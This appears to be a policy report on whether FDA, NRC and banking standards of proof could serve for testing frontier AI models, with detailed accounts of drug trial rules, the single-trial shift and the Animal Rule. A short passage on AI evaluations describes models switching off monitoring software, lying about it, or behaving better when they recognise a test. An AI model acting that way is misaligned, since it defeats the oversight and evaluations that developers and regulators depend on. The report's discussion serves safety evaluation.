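# Substantial evidence, reasonable assurance, and safety and soundness as standards of proof for AI

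## What a standard of proof is, and what the three laws say

A standard of proof is the degree of certainty that a decision-maker must reach before accepting a claim as true. Courts apply such standards to lawsuits and criminal charges. Government agencies apply them when they decide whether a company may do something that could hurt people, and in the United States the standard depends on the industry. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) looks for "substantial evidence" that a drug works before letting a company sell it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) looks for "reasonable assurance" that the public will be safe before licensing a reactor. Bank supervisors are responsible for preserving "safety and soundness" and step in when a bank's conduct threatens it.

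Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now run their own tests before releasing a model, and legislators have begun to ask what those tests should prove. Any of the three older standards could serve as a template, but they differ more than their names suggest. A developer might meet one standard with evidence that would not count under another.

### Burden, preponderance and confidence

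The burden of proof is the duty to produce evidence and to persuade the decision-maker with it. Whoever carries the burden loses if the evidence is missing. For example, a tenant who sues for a deposit and cannot show that she paid one gets nothing, even if the landlord kept no records either. These duties can fall to different people. In NRC hearings, the licence applicant carries the burden of persuasion throughout, but a citizens' group with a specific objection must first produce enough evidence to make it plausible. The NRC's commissioners applied that division in *In the Matter of AmerGen Energy Company, LLC* (2009), a decision about the ageing Oyster Creek reactor in New Jersey, and the objectors lost several points because they had not produced enough evidence.

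Preponderance of the evidence means that a claim is more likely true than not. If jurors think it 51% likely that a driver ran the red light, the injured cyclist wins. The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in *Steadman v. SEC* (1981) that this is the ordinary standard for formal agency hearings. The Securities and Exchange Commission had permanently barred a mutual fund manager from working with investment advisers, and he argued that such a severe penalty required "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard. Seven of the nine justices disagreed, holding that Congress had already chosen preponderance when it wrote the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies make decisions.

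In statistics, a confidence level describes how reliable a method of measurement would be over many repetitions. An engineer who tests 59 randomly chosen valves and finds no fault can state with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of all the valves are faulty. If 5% were faulty, the chance of 59 clean tests in a row would be 0.95 to the power of 59, or about 4.8%.

A confidence level accounts only for chance in sampling, so preponderance should not be treated as a confidence level of 51%. Someone weighing a preponderance must also consider whether the engineer is honest, whether the valves came from the right batch and whether the test resembled the conditions inside the plant. Nobody can put most of that into a formula.

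### What Congress wrote for drugs, reactors and banks

Section 505(d) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (*Title 21—Food and Drugs § 355*) lists seven grounds on which the FDA must refuse a drug. One is "a lack of substantial evidence" that the drug will have the effect its label claims. Congress defined substantial evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations", by qualified experts, from which those experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug works as labelled. The FDA may also accept one such investigation together with confirmatory evidence, which the agency encourages in its 2026 draft guidance.

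So Congress prescribed a type of evidence. The FDA's draft *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) explains why studies need controls. Patients get better or worse on their own, they respond to placebos, and doctors who hope for a result tend to see it. A study needs a comparison to separate the drug's effect from these other influences. A theory of why the drug should work does not meet the definition, however many experts find it convincing.

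The definition applies only to effectiveness. For safety, section 505(d) uses different and looser language. The FDA must refuse an application if it lacks "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable", if the results do not show that the drug is safe, or if the agency has "insufficient information" to tell. Since every drug has adverse effects, reviewers judge safety by asking whether the benefits outweigh the risks, and they need the effectiveness finding to answer. Applying "substantial evidence" to AI safety would therefore mean using a test that Congress wrote for benefits.

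Reactor law has no counterpart to the controlled trial. Section 182(a) of the Atomic Energy Act (govinfo) requires an applicant to supply the information the NRC needs to find that the plant "will provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". Congress did not define adequate protection. The NRC's own regulation, 10 CFR 50.57, *Issuance of operating license* (eCFR), lists the findings the commission must make. The central one, in paragraph (a)(3), is that there is "reasonable assurance" that the licensed activities "can be conducted without endangering the health and safety of the public" and that the operator will comply with the regulations. The commission's 2026 rules for new reactor types, in Part 53 (eCFR), repeat this wording, although the NRC has also proposed its most comprehensive update of reactor licensing in decades.

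These texts require a degree of confidence but leave its size to judgment. Objectors at the Oyster Creek nuclear plant argued that the operator should show with 95% confidence that a corroded steel liner would stay thick enough. The NRC refused to equate reasonable assurance with that percentage or any other, and said that it rests on "sound technical judgment of the particulars of a case" and on compliance with the regulations. The operator had to prove compliance by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it was more likely than not. Proof at that level could still be reassuring because the requirements themselves contained a margin, with the liner having to withstand twice the stress that engineers expected in a postulated accident.

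The law can also require reasonable assurance about different claims at different times. In *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a breeder reactor near Toledo that three labour unions opposed. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, had allowed construction after finding reasonable assurance about a facility "of the general type proposed". Before the plant could operate, the company would have to provide the same assurance, in almost the same words, about the final design, which was much more specific.

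A bank, unlike a new drug or an unlicensed reactor, is already operating when its supervisor judges it. Section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, which appears in the Federal Reserve's *Termination of Status as Insured Depository Institution*, lets the supervising agency bring charges if it believes that a bank is engaging, has engaged or is about to engage in "an unsafe or unsound practice". The agency serves a notice that states the facts, and a hearing normally follows within 30 to 60 days. The agency may order the bank to stop only if the bank consents or if the agency finds, on the hearing record, that the practice "has been established". The order may also limit the bank's growth, make it sell particular loans or require it to hire qualified officers.

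The supervisor has to show a breach of a standard of conduct, but Congress never defined the breach. Some courts have relied on John Horne, a savings-bank regulator who told Congress in 1966 that the phrase covers conduct "contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation" that could lead to abnormal risk or loss. Two of the banking agencies kept the prudence requirement when they adopted a narrower definition in the Federal Register (2026). A bank that lends carefully and loses money anyway has not breached the standard, because taking risks is part of its business. This kind of rule works only in an industry that has generally accepted standards, which banks have had a long time to develop.

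### The same words elsewhere in the law

"Substantial evidence" has a second and more common meaning in American law. When a company appeals an agency's decision, the court usually checks only whether the record contains "such relevant evidence as a reasonable mind might accept as adequate" to support the agency's finding. If it does, the court lets the finding stand without reweighing the evidence, even if the judges would have decided otherwise. In *Steadman*, the fund manager argued that the phrase had only this meaning wherever it appeared in the Administrative Procedure Act. The U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress had used the phrase in two senses in the Act. Under the section on hearings, the agency must weigh the evidence, while under the section on appeals, the court checks only that the evidence is adequate.

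Drug law uses "substantial evidence" in two senses. Section 505(d) defines the phrase for approving and withdrawing drugs, and it sets a high standard, since a drug company must give the FDA well-controlled investigations. A few paragraphs later, the U.S. Code makes the FDA's factual findings conclusive on appeal "if supported by substantial evidence", and here the phrase has the meaning judges give it, which requires only modest support. A company whose drug is refused will therefore find it hard to win on appeal, because it must persuade a court that the FDA's findings lacked even that. An AI bill that used the phrase without defining it would leave courts to guess which meaning applied.

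The law on medical devices also uses the phrase "reasonable assurance." Makers of the riskiest devices, such as heart valves, must give the FDA reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. The FDA accepts a wider range of evidence for devices than for drugs, including studies without matched controls and well-documented case histories. It judges safety by whether the probable health benefits outweigh the probable risks. The reactor regulation doesn't weigh benefits against risks. Its finding concerns danger to the public, so the electricity a plant would produce doesn't count toward it.

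Auditors use "reasonable assurance" in yet another way, to mean a high but not absolute level of confidence that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement. This assurance covers only the accuracy of the accounts, which can be accurate even if the company is close to bankruptcy. If an auditor gave reasonable assurance in this sense about an AI developer's safety report, the public would have good reason to believe the report was accurate, but the model it described could still be dangerous.

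### Five questions for every case

Five questions show what a standard of proof requires in practice: what must someone show, who must show it, what evidence counts, how sure must the decision-maker be, and what happens if the evidence is missing? The answers below are for the three laws as written.

| | New drug | Reactor operating licence | Order against a bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must someone show? | The drug has the effect on its label; separately, it is safe for that use | The plant can run without endangering the public, and in compliance with the rules | The bank engaged, or is about to engage, in an unsafe or unsound practice |
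| Who must show it? | The company | The company | The supervisor |
| What evidence counts? | For effectiveness, adequate and well-controlled investigations, or one plus confirmatory evidence | No fixed type: calculations, measurements, inspections, expert testimony | No fixed type: whatever enters the hearing record |
| How sure must the decision-maker be? | Qualified experts could fairly and responsibly conclude that the drug works | Reasonable assurance, with compliance proved by a preponderance | A preponderance |
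| What if the evidence is missing? | The FDA refuses the drug | The NRC issues no licence | The supervisor cannot issue a final order, and the bank carries on |

The last row matters most when the science is unsettled, because the burden of proof decides the outcome when nobody has good evidence. Under the drug and reactor laws, uncertainty keeps the product out of use, while under the bank law the business keeps running.

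This difference arises because the burden falls on whoever asks for a change. The Administrative Procedure Act places it on whoever proposes an order, and the NRC's *Burden of proof* rule places it on "the applicant or the proponent of an order". A company that needs permission must therefore make the case for it, but once the company has permission, the agency is usually the one asking for a change. Even in drug law, the FDA cannot withdraw an approved drug for ineffectiveness without notice, an opportunity for a hearing and a finding, on the basis of new information, that substantial evidence is lacking. Whether an AI developer or the agency had to make the case would therefore usually depend on whether the developer needed a licence before release or could release a model and wait for an objection.

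None of the three laws is as absolute as the table makes it look. The FDA lets companies give unapproved drugs to volunteers in trials, because otherwise they could never produce the evidence. The NRC can likewise authorise a new plant to run at up to 1% of full power for testing. The exceptions in bank law instead favour the supervisor. If a bank's books are so incomplete that the supervisor cannot work out its financial condition, the supervisor may serve a notice of charges and issue a temporary order before any hearing. The bank then has ten days to ask a court to lift the order. The supervisor may also treat a poor examination rating as an unsafe practice if the bank doesn't correct the deficiency.

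### What AI developers test before release

Most of the evidence that frontier developers could offer under any of these standards comes from evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what the developer can prevent it from doing.

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do. Testers might ask it difficult questions about handling viruses, or see whether it can break into a protected machine on a simulated computer network. Success is strong evidence that the ability exists, but failure is harder to interpret because a better prompt, more attempts or extra software tools sometimes bring out an ability that the testers missed. Some researchers also run uplift trials, which compare people working with the model to people working without it. If a model clearly lacks a dangerous ability, the argument for release can rest largely on that. If it has the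 ability, or if the testers cannot rule it out, the developer must argue from the model's behaviour and the barriers to misuse. Developers increasingly set out such reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Evaluations of tendencies measure what a model does when it has a choice. Testers build a scenario, perhaps an office task that the model could finish sooner by switching off the software that monitors it, and count how often it does so or lies about it afterwards. If the model recognises an unrealistic scenario as a test, it may behave better than it would in ordinary use, and the count would then understate how often it misbehaves there.

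Safeguard evaluations measure how well the developer can stop a model from causing harm that it is able to cause. The safeguards include training the model to refuse, filtering out dangerous answers, and monitoring users' accounts. Red teams, who act as attackers at the developer's request, try to get past these safeguards and record how many attacks work and how long each took to find. As with the 59 valves, a filter that stops all 59 of 59 randomly chosen attacks supports the claim that fewer than 5% of attacks would succeed, but only for attacks drawn at random from the same collection. Unlike valves, attackers look for weaknesses the test missed, and someone who finds one attack that works can reuse it and share it.

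## Drug approval: from two controlled trials to one

Drug law requires adequate and well-controlled investigations, which the FDA defines in 21 CFR 314.126 (*Adequate and well-controlled studies*, 2010). The agency last amended the regulation in 2002, and the wording was still the same in August 2026, even though the number of trials the agency expects has changed a great deal.

### What makes a trial adequate and well-controlled

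Suppose a company gives a new pill for back pain to 200 patients, and a month later 140 of them feel better. This doesn't show whether the pill works, because people tend to see a doctor when their pain is at its worst, so many of the 140 would have improved anyway. The regulation lists seven features of a good study, and each one removes a different reason why an ineffective pill might appear to work.

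Before the trial, the researchers write a protocol that states its objectives and how they plan to analyse the results. This stops them from choosing the analysis after they have seen the data. If they measured twenty unrelated outcomes for a useless pill, each with a 2.5% chance of a favourable fluke, they would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one. Without a protocol, they could present that outcome as the one they had meant to test.

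The study must also compare the drug with a control, and the FDA recognises five kinds. The comparison group may receive a placebo, a different dose of the same drug, no treatment, or a drug already known to work. The fifth kind is a historical control, in which researchers compare their patients with earlier ones whose disease ran a well-documented course. Historical controls are usually for special cases, such as cancers with high and predictable mortality, or general anaesthetics, whose effect is obvious. If patients on the new drug and patients on an established one do equally well, either both drugs worked or neither did, so the company has to explain why the established drug should have worked in that trial.

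Researchers must select patients who have the disease, because people without it will do well on any treatment and make it harder to tell whether the drug works. They then divide the patients into groups, usually at random. If doctors decided who got the new pill, they might favour younger or fitter patients, which would make the pill look more effective than it is. Blinding means hiding from patients, staff or both who is taking which pill, so that their hopes do not affect what they report.

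The remaining two features concern measurement and analysis. The measure of success must be well defined and reliable, or a hopeful observer could stretch the meaning of "improved". The analysis must check that the groups were comparable and account for any early looks at the data. A company that looked every month and stopped at the first good result would be more likely to get one by chance.

A trial can have all seven features on paper and still fail. The FDA gives two examples in its 2026 draft guidance. In one, so many patients drop out that the missing data could bias the result. In the other, an effect of the drug reveals who is taking it, and the outcome is how far patients walk in six minutes, which depends partly on how hard they try.

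The regulation also requires the company to standardise the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity and dosage form, because a result for one product is weak evidence about a different one. Similarly, if an AI developer retrained its model after testing it, the test results would be weak evidence about the new version. The director of the FDA's drug centre may waive any of the seven features for a particular study. A company that asks for a waiver must explain why the feature does not suit the study, what it did instead and why the result is still substantial evidence.

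Uncontrolled studies can support a controlled study and yield useful safety data, but they cannot establish effectiveness on their own. The FDA will not consider isolated case reports.

### Why doctors' beliefs do not count

Until 1962, a company had to show only that its drug was safe. Congress then added the effectiveness requirement and applied it to most drugs already on the market, giving their makers two years to produce the evidence. The FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to review about 4,000 drugs. The Academy's expert panels examined about 16,500 claims and found that 70% lacked substantial evidence. They found only 434 drugs effective for every use their makers claimed.

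Hynson, Westcott and Dunning, which sold Lutrexin for premature labour, threatened miscarriage and painful periods, was one of the companies that fared badly. It had sent the review panel a list of published articles, an unpublished study and a sample testimonial letter. The panel wanted more evidence, and the company sent some, but the head of the FDA found that inadequate too. He withdrew approval without a hearing, under a new rule that gave hearings only to companies with at least some evidence from controlled studies.

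The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the FDA's rules in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott and Dunning* (1973). Justice Douglas wrote that the hearings before the 1962 law had shown a marked concern that doctors' beliefs, "no matter how fervently held, are treacherous". Nobody in the case disputed that the study features the FDA listed expressed established scientific principles. The Court also noted that Congress had replaced "preponderance" with "substantial evidence". The FDA therefore gives testimonials no weight, even against a weak study.

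The burden of proof stayed with the company, although it usually falls on whoever asks for a change. Under *Hynson*, a company that could not produce substantial evidence lost approval for a drug it had sold lawfully for years.

Hynson did win a hearing. A majority of the justices thought its material was good enough to earn one, though the opinion does not explain why. The FDA may skip the hearing only if a study's flaws conclusively disqualify it under the regulations. The Court was therefore strict about what counts as evidence, but more generous about who may argue that they have it. Under the same standard, an AI developer that relied on its own experts' confidence, or on a lack of user complaints, would have no qualifying evidence to present.

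### How two trials became one

Congress used the plural "investigations" in 1962, and officials typically took this to mean at least two controlled trials. In 1997 Congress amended the law to let the FDA accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence. The agency long treated this as an exception, and its *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2019), an earlier draft of the current guidance, still put the two-trial route first.

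Practice had moved faster than the guidance. Two pivotal trials (large late-stage studies meant to prove effectiveness) supported about 81% of approvals in the mid-1990s and about 53% by 2015–2017, according to earlier research cited in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026). The paper examined every new drug the FDA approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 approvals most often rested on one study. By 2024, 66% of the new drugs that the FDA's drug centre approved rested on a single trial, according to figures from the research firm AgencyIQ in BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*.

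The announcement came in a medical journal in February 2026, in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026). Martin Makary was then the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad ran its centre for biologics, which covers products like vaccines and gene therapies. They conceded that a second trial makes a false success less likely. If a company tests an inert substance, the chance of a false success is 250 in 10,000 with one trial and about 6 in 10,000 with two. But they argued that companies now rarely test inert substances, because researchers often know how a drug should act in the body and can measure whether it does.

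Their example was imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 because it improved patients' blood counts. Its mechanism was well understood, and the later fall in deaths was large enough to appear in national cancer statistics. They also put the cost of a pivotal trial at $30 million to $150 million. *From Signal to Certainty*, a paper arguing that drugs for chronic lung disease need more than one trial, gives a median of about $19 million but accepts that a second trial could nearly double development costs.

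### How many successes are false

The figures of 250 and 6 describe what happens to useless drugs. But a patient wants to know how likely a drug that passed its trials is to be useless. That depends on how many of the candidates worked to begin with.

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 candidate drugs, 100 work. Each trial has 90% power, meaning it detects a working drug nine times in ten. The threshold for success is a one-sided significance level of 0.025, so a useless drug passes 2.5% of the time. If the two trials are independent, a useless drug passes both with probability 0.025 × 0.025, or 0.000625.

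| | One trial | Two trials, both must succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Working drugs that pass, out of 100 | 90 | 81 |
| Useless drugs that pass, out of 900 | 22.5 | about 0.6 |
| Share of passing drugs that are useless | 20% | 0.7% |

The second trial removes nearly all the false successes, but it also rejects nine more drugs that work.

The assumption that 10% of candidates work is probably too low for drugs that reach late-stage trials. It implies that only about 11% of those trials would succeed, whereas *Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology* (2026) gives success rates of 25% to 30% for the third and last phase. With the same power and threshold, those rates imply that between a quarter and a third of the candidates work, and that about 6% or 7% of single-trial successes are false. That is far below the earlier 20%, but still about thirty times the rate with two trials.

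Prasad and Makary's argument about modern biology amounts to claiming that more drug candidates now work. If they are right, more late-stage trials should succeed. The figures in *Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology* do not show such an increase. One of its sources reported that success rates fell from 28% to 18%, but that source dates from 2011 and is too old to show whether today's drugs do better.

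A company can also get the statistical protection of two trials from one large one. If it sets the significance threshold at 0.000625 and keeps the power at 90%, it needs about 1.9 times as many patients as an ordinary trial, slightly fewer than two ordinary trials combined. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, told Al-Faruque that many of the large heart-disease trials he had worked on essentially met the statistical criteria of two (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*).

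One large trial cannot reveal a flaw in its own design. If the researchers measured the wrong thing, enrolling more patients would only make the wrong answer more precise. The FDA points out in its draft that running the identical trial twice doesn't help much either, because both would share the flaw. Two trials with different designs are more persuasive. The agency's example is a diabetes drug that works both in patients who are only dieting and exercising and in patients already taking two or three other medicines.

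### The terms of the June 2026 draft

The draft guidance gives companies two main ways to rely on a single trial. One is to support it with strong confirmatory evidence, which the FDA generally expects to come from other controlled trials, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease or of approved drugs that work in the same way. For example, if the FDA has approved a cancer drug for patients whose earlier treatment failed, the company could use the trial results from those patients when it seeks approval for newly diagnosed patients.

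If no such trials exist, the single trial must be "highly persuasive". The FDA expects it to enroll a broad range of patients, including enough Americans, at several sites, and to measure an outcome that matters, such as death or irreversible illness. The results should be consistent across secondary outcomes and subgroups, and very little data should be missing. With a trial of this quality, the early studies that justified running it may be enough to confirm its results.

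The draft is stricter than the February article suggests. Prasad and Makary listed mechanism and animal models alongside related trials as possible confirmation. In the draft, evidence of mechanism mostly has a supporting role, and the FDA discusses it as confirmation for an ordinary trial only under "flexibility" for diseases that are serious, rare or without good treatments. Even then, scientists should understand the disease well and the drug should act on its main cause, as when it corrects the defect from a single faulty gene.

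The significance level can be stricter or looser than the usual one-sided 0.025. The FDA warns that 0.025 may not prevent enough false positives when a drug had little chance of working before the trial. The 20% in the first column of the 1,000-drug example illustrates this problem. The agency may also accept a looser threshold where flexibility applies, because rejecting a drug that works would do more harm in those cases. The company should agree on the threshold with the FDA in advance.

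Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a law firm's analysis, suggests the draft could shift the burden onto the FDA to justify asking for a second trial. The company would still have to prove the drug works. But if the FDA found one trial unrepresentative or too small to judge safety, the company could respond with a better single trial instead of a second one.

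### The critics and the reply

Much of the early criticism concerned how the FDA made the change. Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, asked Al-Faruque who had taken part in the decision and what data lay behind it. He said a two-page opinion piece was no substitute for a detailed explanation. Califf found the ideas reasonable and noted that more than half of approvals already rested on one trial, but he thought the article was too short to set out a policy. Richard Pazdur, who led the FDA's cancer work for many years, said the one-trial policy and how the agency announced it were among his reasons for leaving. The June draft, released four months after the article declared the new default, supplied much of the missing detail and invited public comment.

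Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, objected to the substance of the change. He told BioSpace's *It's Official* that he had worked on drugs that did very well in a first study and less well in a second. A second trial is meant to catch drugs that succeeded in the first by chance, though some of the drugs he described may have worked, since a trial with 90% power misses one working drug in ten.

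Prasad and Makary had anticipated the charge that they were lowering standards. They wrote that even when two trials were the default, the FDA approved drugs that later proved unsafe or ineffective, and that no number of trials helps if the comparison treatment is out of date or the company chose its analysis after the trial. They also argued that reviewers with one trial to read could examine it more closely, and that the FDA could still ask for a second, for example if a drug's mechanism was unclear or the trial measured only a short-term effect. They are right about bad trials, but none of this shows that one good trial is as convincing as two good ones.

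Relying on a single trial also means that one serious failure can leave a company with no sound trial. Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, a trade column from December 2026, gives an example in which each trial has a 4% chance of a serious failure, such as a fault in how the company stores or distributes the drug. The chance of ending up with no sound trial is then 4% with one trial and 0.16% with two independent trials. The column also reports that the European Medicines Agency has accepted single trials since 2001 if the results are exceptionally compelling, but that the agency's leaders argued in September 2026 against making one trial a "rigid, default position".

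The FDA had not finalised the guidance by early December 2026. The comment period closed on 22 September, and the FDA's web page marks the document "Not for implementation". Both officials who wrote the February article have left office. Companies can nonetheless win approval with one trial, because the 1997 amendment already permits it.

### Proving that a harm is absent

All of this concerns effectiveness. For safety, the FDA rules keep the statute's looser wording, "all methods reasonably applicable", and do not require a controlled trial. A drug with greater risks may need a larger and more certain benefit. A trial big enough to show that a drug works may be too small or too short to show that it is safe.

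Proving that a drug does no harm also differs from proving that it works. A company shows that a drug works by showing that its effect is greater than zero, but it cannot show that a harm is exactly zero, because every trial leaves some uncertainty. Finding no significant difference in harm is not enough either, because a trial with very few people can easily miss a real difference.

FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), a guidance on drugs for type 2 diabetes, addressed this problem. Companies could win approval by showing that a drug lowered blood sugar, a surrogate endpoint for some of the disease's long-term complications. But heart disease is the leading cause of death among people with diabetes, and a drug could lower blood sugar while causing heart attacks. The FDA asked companies to estimate the risk ratio, which is the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events among patients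 taking the drug, divided by the rate in the comparison group, so a ratio of 1 means no added risk.

The company then had to calculate the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, the range of ratios reasonably consistent with its data. If the upper end was above 1.8, the company needed more data before applying. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the FDA could approve the drug if the benefits justified it, but the company would generally have to run another trial afterwards to show that the upper end was below 1.3. If it was below 1.3, the company generally didn't need another trial.

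The table shows how this works for four hypothetical results, with groups of equal size and approximate intervals.

| Events with the drug | Events without it | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.42 to 2.40 | Too little data to apply |
| 60 | 60 | 1.0 | 0.70 to 1.43 | Approval possible, with a further trial afterwards |
| 120 | 120 | 1.0 | 0.78 to 1.29 | Approval possible, generally with no further trial |
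| 300 | 200 | 1.5 | 1.25 to 1.79 | Below the 1.8 limit, but not reassuring |

The first three drugs look equally safe, and only the amount of evidence differs. The company with 10 events in each group fails because it cannot rule out that its drug more than doubles the risk. Missing evidence therefore counts against the company, as it does when a company has to show that a drug is effective. An AI developer that ran a short test and found nothing dangerous would be in the same position.

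The last row shows that the limit could not be the whole rule. The drug meets the limit because the upper end is just below 1.8, but the lower end is well above 1, so the drug almost certainly does harm. The FDA gave an estimate of 1.5 as an example of a result that would not be reassuring even with an upper end below 1.8.

The FDA also asked companies to make their trials more likely to detect the harm. The trials were to include older patients and people with advanced diabetes or kidney trouble, who were likely to take the drug and more likely to have heart attacks. An independent committee would decide which events counted as heart attacks or strokes without knowing who had taken the drug. Trials would probably have to last at least two years, instead of the typical three to six months.

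Companies ran many such trials. None of those completed by 2020 showed a higher risk of heart attacks and strokes caused by blocked arteries, and some showed a lower risk. In 2018, the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the limits of 1.8 and 1.3 still made sense. Two years later, it withdrew the guidance and proposed a replacement, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), which instead recommends a minimum amount of experience with the drug. At least 1,500 patients should take it for a year and 500 for two years, and the trials should include minimum numbers of patients who are over 65 or have heart or kidney disease.

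If a side effect affects one patient in 500 within a year, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 1,500 patients followed for a year will have it. That is useful for detecting a rare and unusual reaction, which doctors would notice. It is less useful for heart attacks, because many older people with diabetes have them anyway, and a modest increase would show up only in a comparison with patients who did not take the drug. The FDA could relax its demand because a decade of such comparisons had given reassuring results.

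A similar rule for AI would require a harm that researchers can count, a comparison group and an agreed limit. A developer could probably meet these requirements for wrong medical advice, which is common enough to measure, but not for an engineered epidemic, because there are no events to count. Researchers who run uplift trials therefore measure an earlier step, such as how well people perform a laboratory task with a model's help. The FDA would call that a surrogate endpoint and ask for evidence that it predicts the harm.

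## Drugs that cannot ethically be tested on people: the Animal Rule

Researchers cannot ethically infect volunteers with anthrax or plague to test a treatment, and natural cases are usually too rare for a trial. Since 2002, the FDA has been able to approve such treatments based on animal studies under the Animal Rule (21 CFR 314.600 for drugs and 601.90 for biological products such as antibodies).

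*FDA Experience with Medical Countermeasures under the Animal Rule* (Aebersold, 2011) describes a dispute inside the FDA before the rule existed. In 1996 the Army applied for approval of pyridostigmine, which soldiers had taken in the Gulf War to protect against the nerve gas soman. The drug protected animals, and it acted on the same blood enzyme in people. Paul Leber, who ran the FDA's division for neurological drugs, argued that researchers must first show in humans that the enzyme measurement predicted protection. Robert Temple, another FDA director, thought animal data could in principle show this, though he agreed that the Army's data had not.

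Hardly any nerve gas antidote could have satisfied Leber's cautious position, because it required human evidence that nobody could ethically collect. The 2002 rule was closer to Temple's view and set four conditions.

### The four conditions

The Animal Rule covers only treatments for serious or life-threatening conditions caused by lethal or permanently disabling substances or infections. Companies can use it only if researchers cannot study the treatment during real outbreaks or accidents and no other approval route is open. Like trials in people, the animal studies must be adequate and well-controlled.

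Scientists must understand reasonably well how the substance does its damage and how the drug prevents it. Ordinary drugs don't need this explanation if a trial shows that patients recover. The FDA's *New Drug and Biological Drug Products* (2002), which announced the rule, points out that quinine and the smallpox vaccine both came before the germ theory of disease. When the evidence comes from animals, the explanation is a large part of the reason to expect the same result in people. One commenter wanted the FDA to drop the requirement because it is hard to say when anyone understands something "reasonably well". The agency kept it and left the degree of understanding to judgment.

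The drug must work in more than one species that scientists expect to respond as humans do. Success in a second species makes it more likely that the result applies to people, whereas repeating an experiment in rabbits only confirms the result for rabbits. Pyridostigmine protected monkeys and guinea pigs well against the nerve agent soman but did much less for rabbits and some other rodents. Researchers traced the difference to an enzyme that binds soman. The species that benefited less have a lot of this enzyme, so they already have a defence against soman. Human levels of the enzyme suggested that people would respond more like monkeys and guinea pigs, which gave the Army a reason to rely on those species besides their favourable results. The FDA approved the drug in 2003.

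A single species is enough if scientists have established that it predicts the human response. The FDA's *Product Development Under the Animal Rule* (2015) gives the example of levofloxacin, an antibiotic the agency approved for plague after tests in African green monkeys. Human data on other lung infections supported the result. Smallpox drugs are harder to test, because humans are the only known natural host of smallpox and the disease no longer exists in nature. Companies therefore test these drugs against related viruses in animals, such as monkeypox in monkeys and rabbitpox in rabbits.

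The outcome researchers measure in the animals must relate clearly to the desired benefit in humans, generally survival or the prevention of severe illness. Finally, the company must have enough data on how the drug moves through and acts on the body, in both animals and humans, to choose an effective human dose.

The company still has to test safety in people, usually healthy volunteers. It must also submit a plan to study the drug in patients if an emergency makes that feasible and ethical, and must carry out that study with due diligence. If the study fails to confirm the benefit, or the company neglects it, the FDA may withdraw approval after a hearing. Patients must receive a plain explanation that the evidence of effectiveness came from animals alone.

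### Raxibacumab for inhalational anthrax

In 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. Eleven people developed the inhaled form of the disease, and five died despite intensive treatment. Antibiotics kill the bacteria but have no direct effect on toxin already in the blood. After the attacks, Human Genome Sciences began developing raxibacumab, an antibody that blocks the part of the toxin that lets it enter cells.

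The company exposed rabbits and monkeys to about 200 times the spore dose that kills half of such animals. The survival figures below come from the drug's 2012 label, the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*.

| Experiment | Survivors without raxibacumab | Survivors with raxibacumab (40 mg/kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Monkeys, treated at first signs of infection | 0 of 12 | 9 of 14 (64%) |
| Rabbits, treated at first signs | 0 of 17 | 8 of 18 (44%) |
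| Rabbits, second experiment | 0 of 24 | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Rabbits, all on an antibiotic, treated after 84 hours | 24 of 37 (65%) | 32 of 39 (82%) |

The first three rows leave little doubt that the antibody works in these animals. Fewer animals survived on half the dose, as one would expect if the drug was responsible. But a doctor would also give a patient antibiotics, and 95% to 100% of animals survived on antibiotics alone if treatment began at the first signs of illness, so the antibody had almost no room to improve survival.

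In October 2009, the FDA's outside advisers voted 16 to 7 that the animal results predicted a response in humans, and 17 to 6 that the agency should ask whether the drug added any benefit to antibiotics. One adviser calculated that it would take about 400 animals to tell 95% survival from 85%. The FDA asked the company for more information instead of approving the drug. The government had already ordered 65,000 doses for its emergency stockpile, which shows that it can decide to buy a drug for emergencies before the FDA accepts the evidence that it works.

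The company responded with a study of sicker rabbits. It exposed 180 rabbits to anthrax and waited 84 hours, by which time 104 had died, then gave the survivors an antibiotic with or without raxibacumab. Survival on the antibiotic alone was now 65%, closer to the 55% among the patients of 2001. Survival with raxibacumab added was 82%, but if the antibody had no effect, chance would still produce a difference this large about 9% of the time, which is above the usual 5% limit. According to Tsai and Morris (2015), in *Approval of Raxibacumab for the Treatment of Inhalation Anthrax*, the advisers nevertheless voted overwhelmingly in November 2012 that the combination would benefit patients. By their account, the extra animal studies took two years and cost more than $10 million. Tsai worked for the government agency that had funded the drug.

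The FDA approved raxibacumab that December. Technically, the company did not have to show that its drug improved on antibiotics. The agency had dropped a similar requirement from the 2002 rule after the anthrax letters, reasoning that some patients cannot tolerate a given drug and that supplies might run short.

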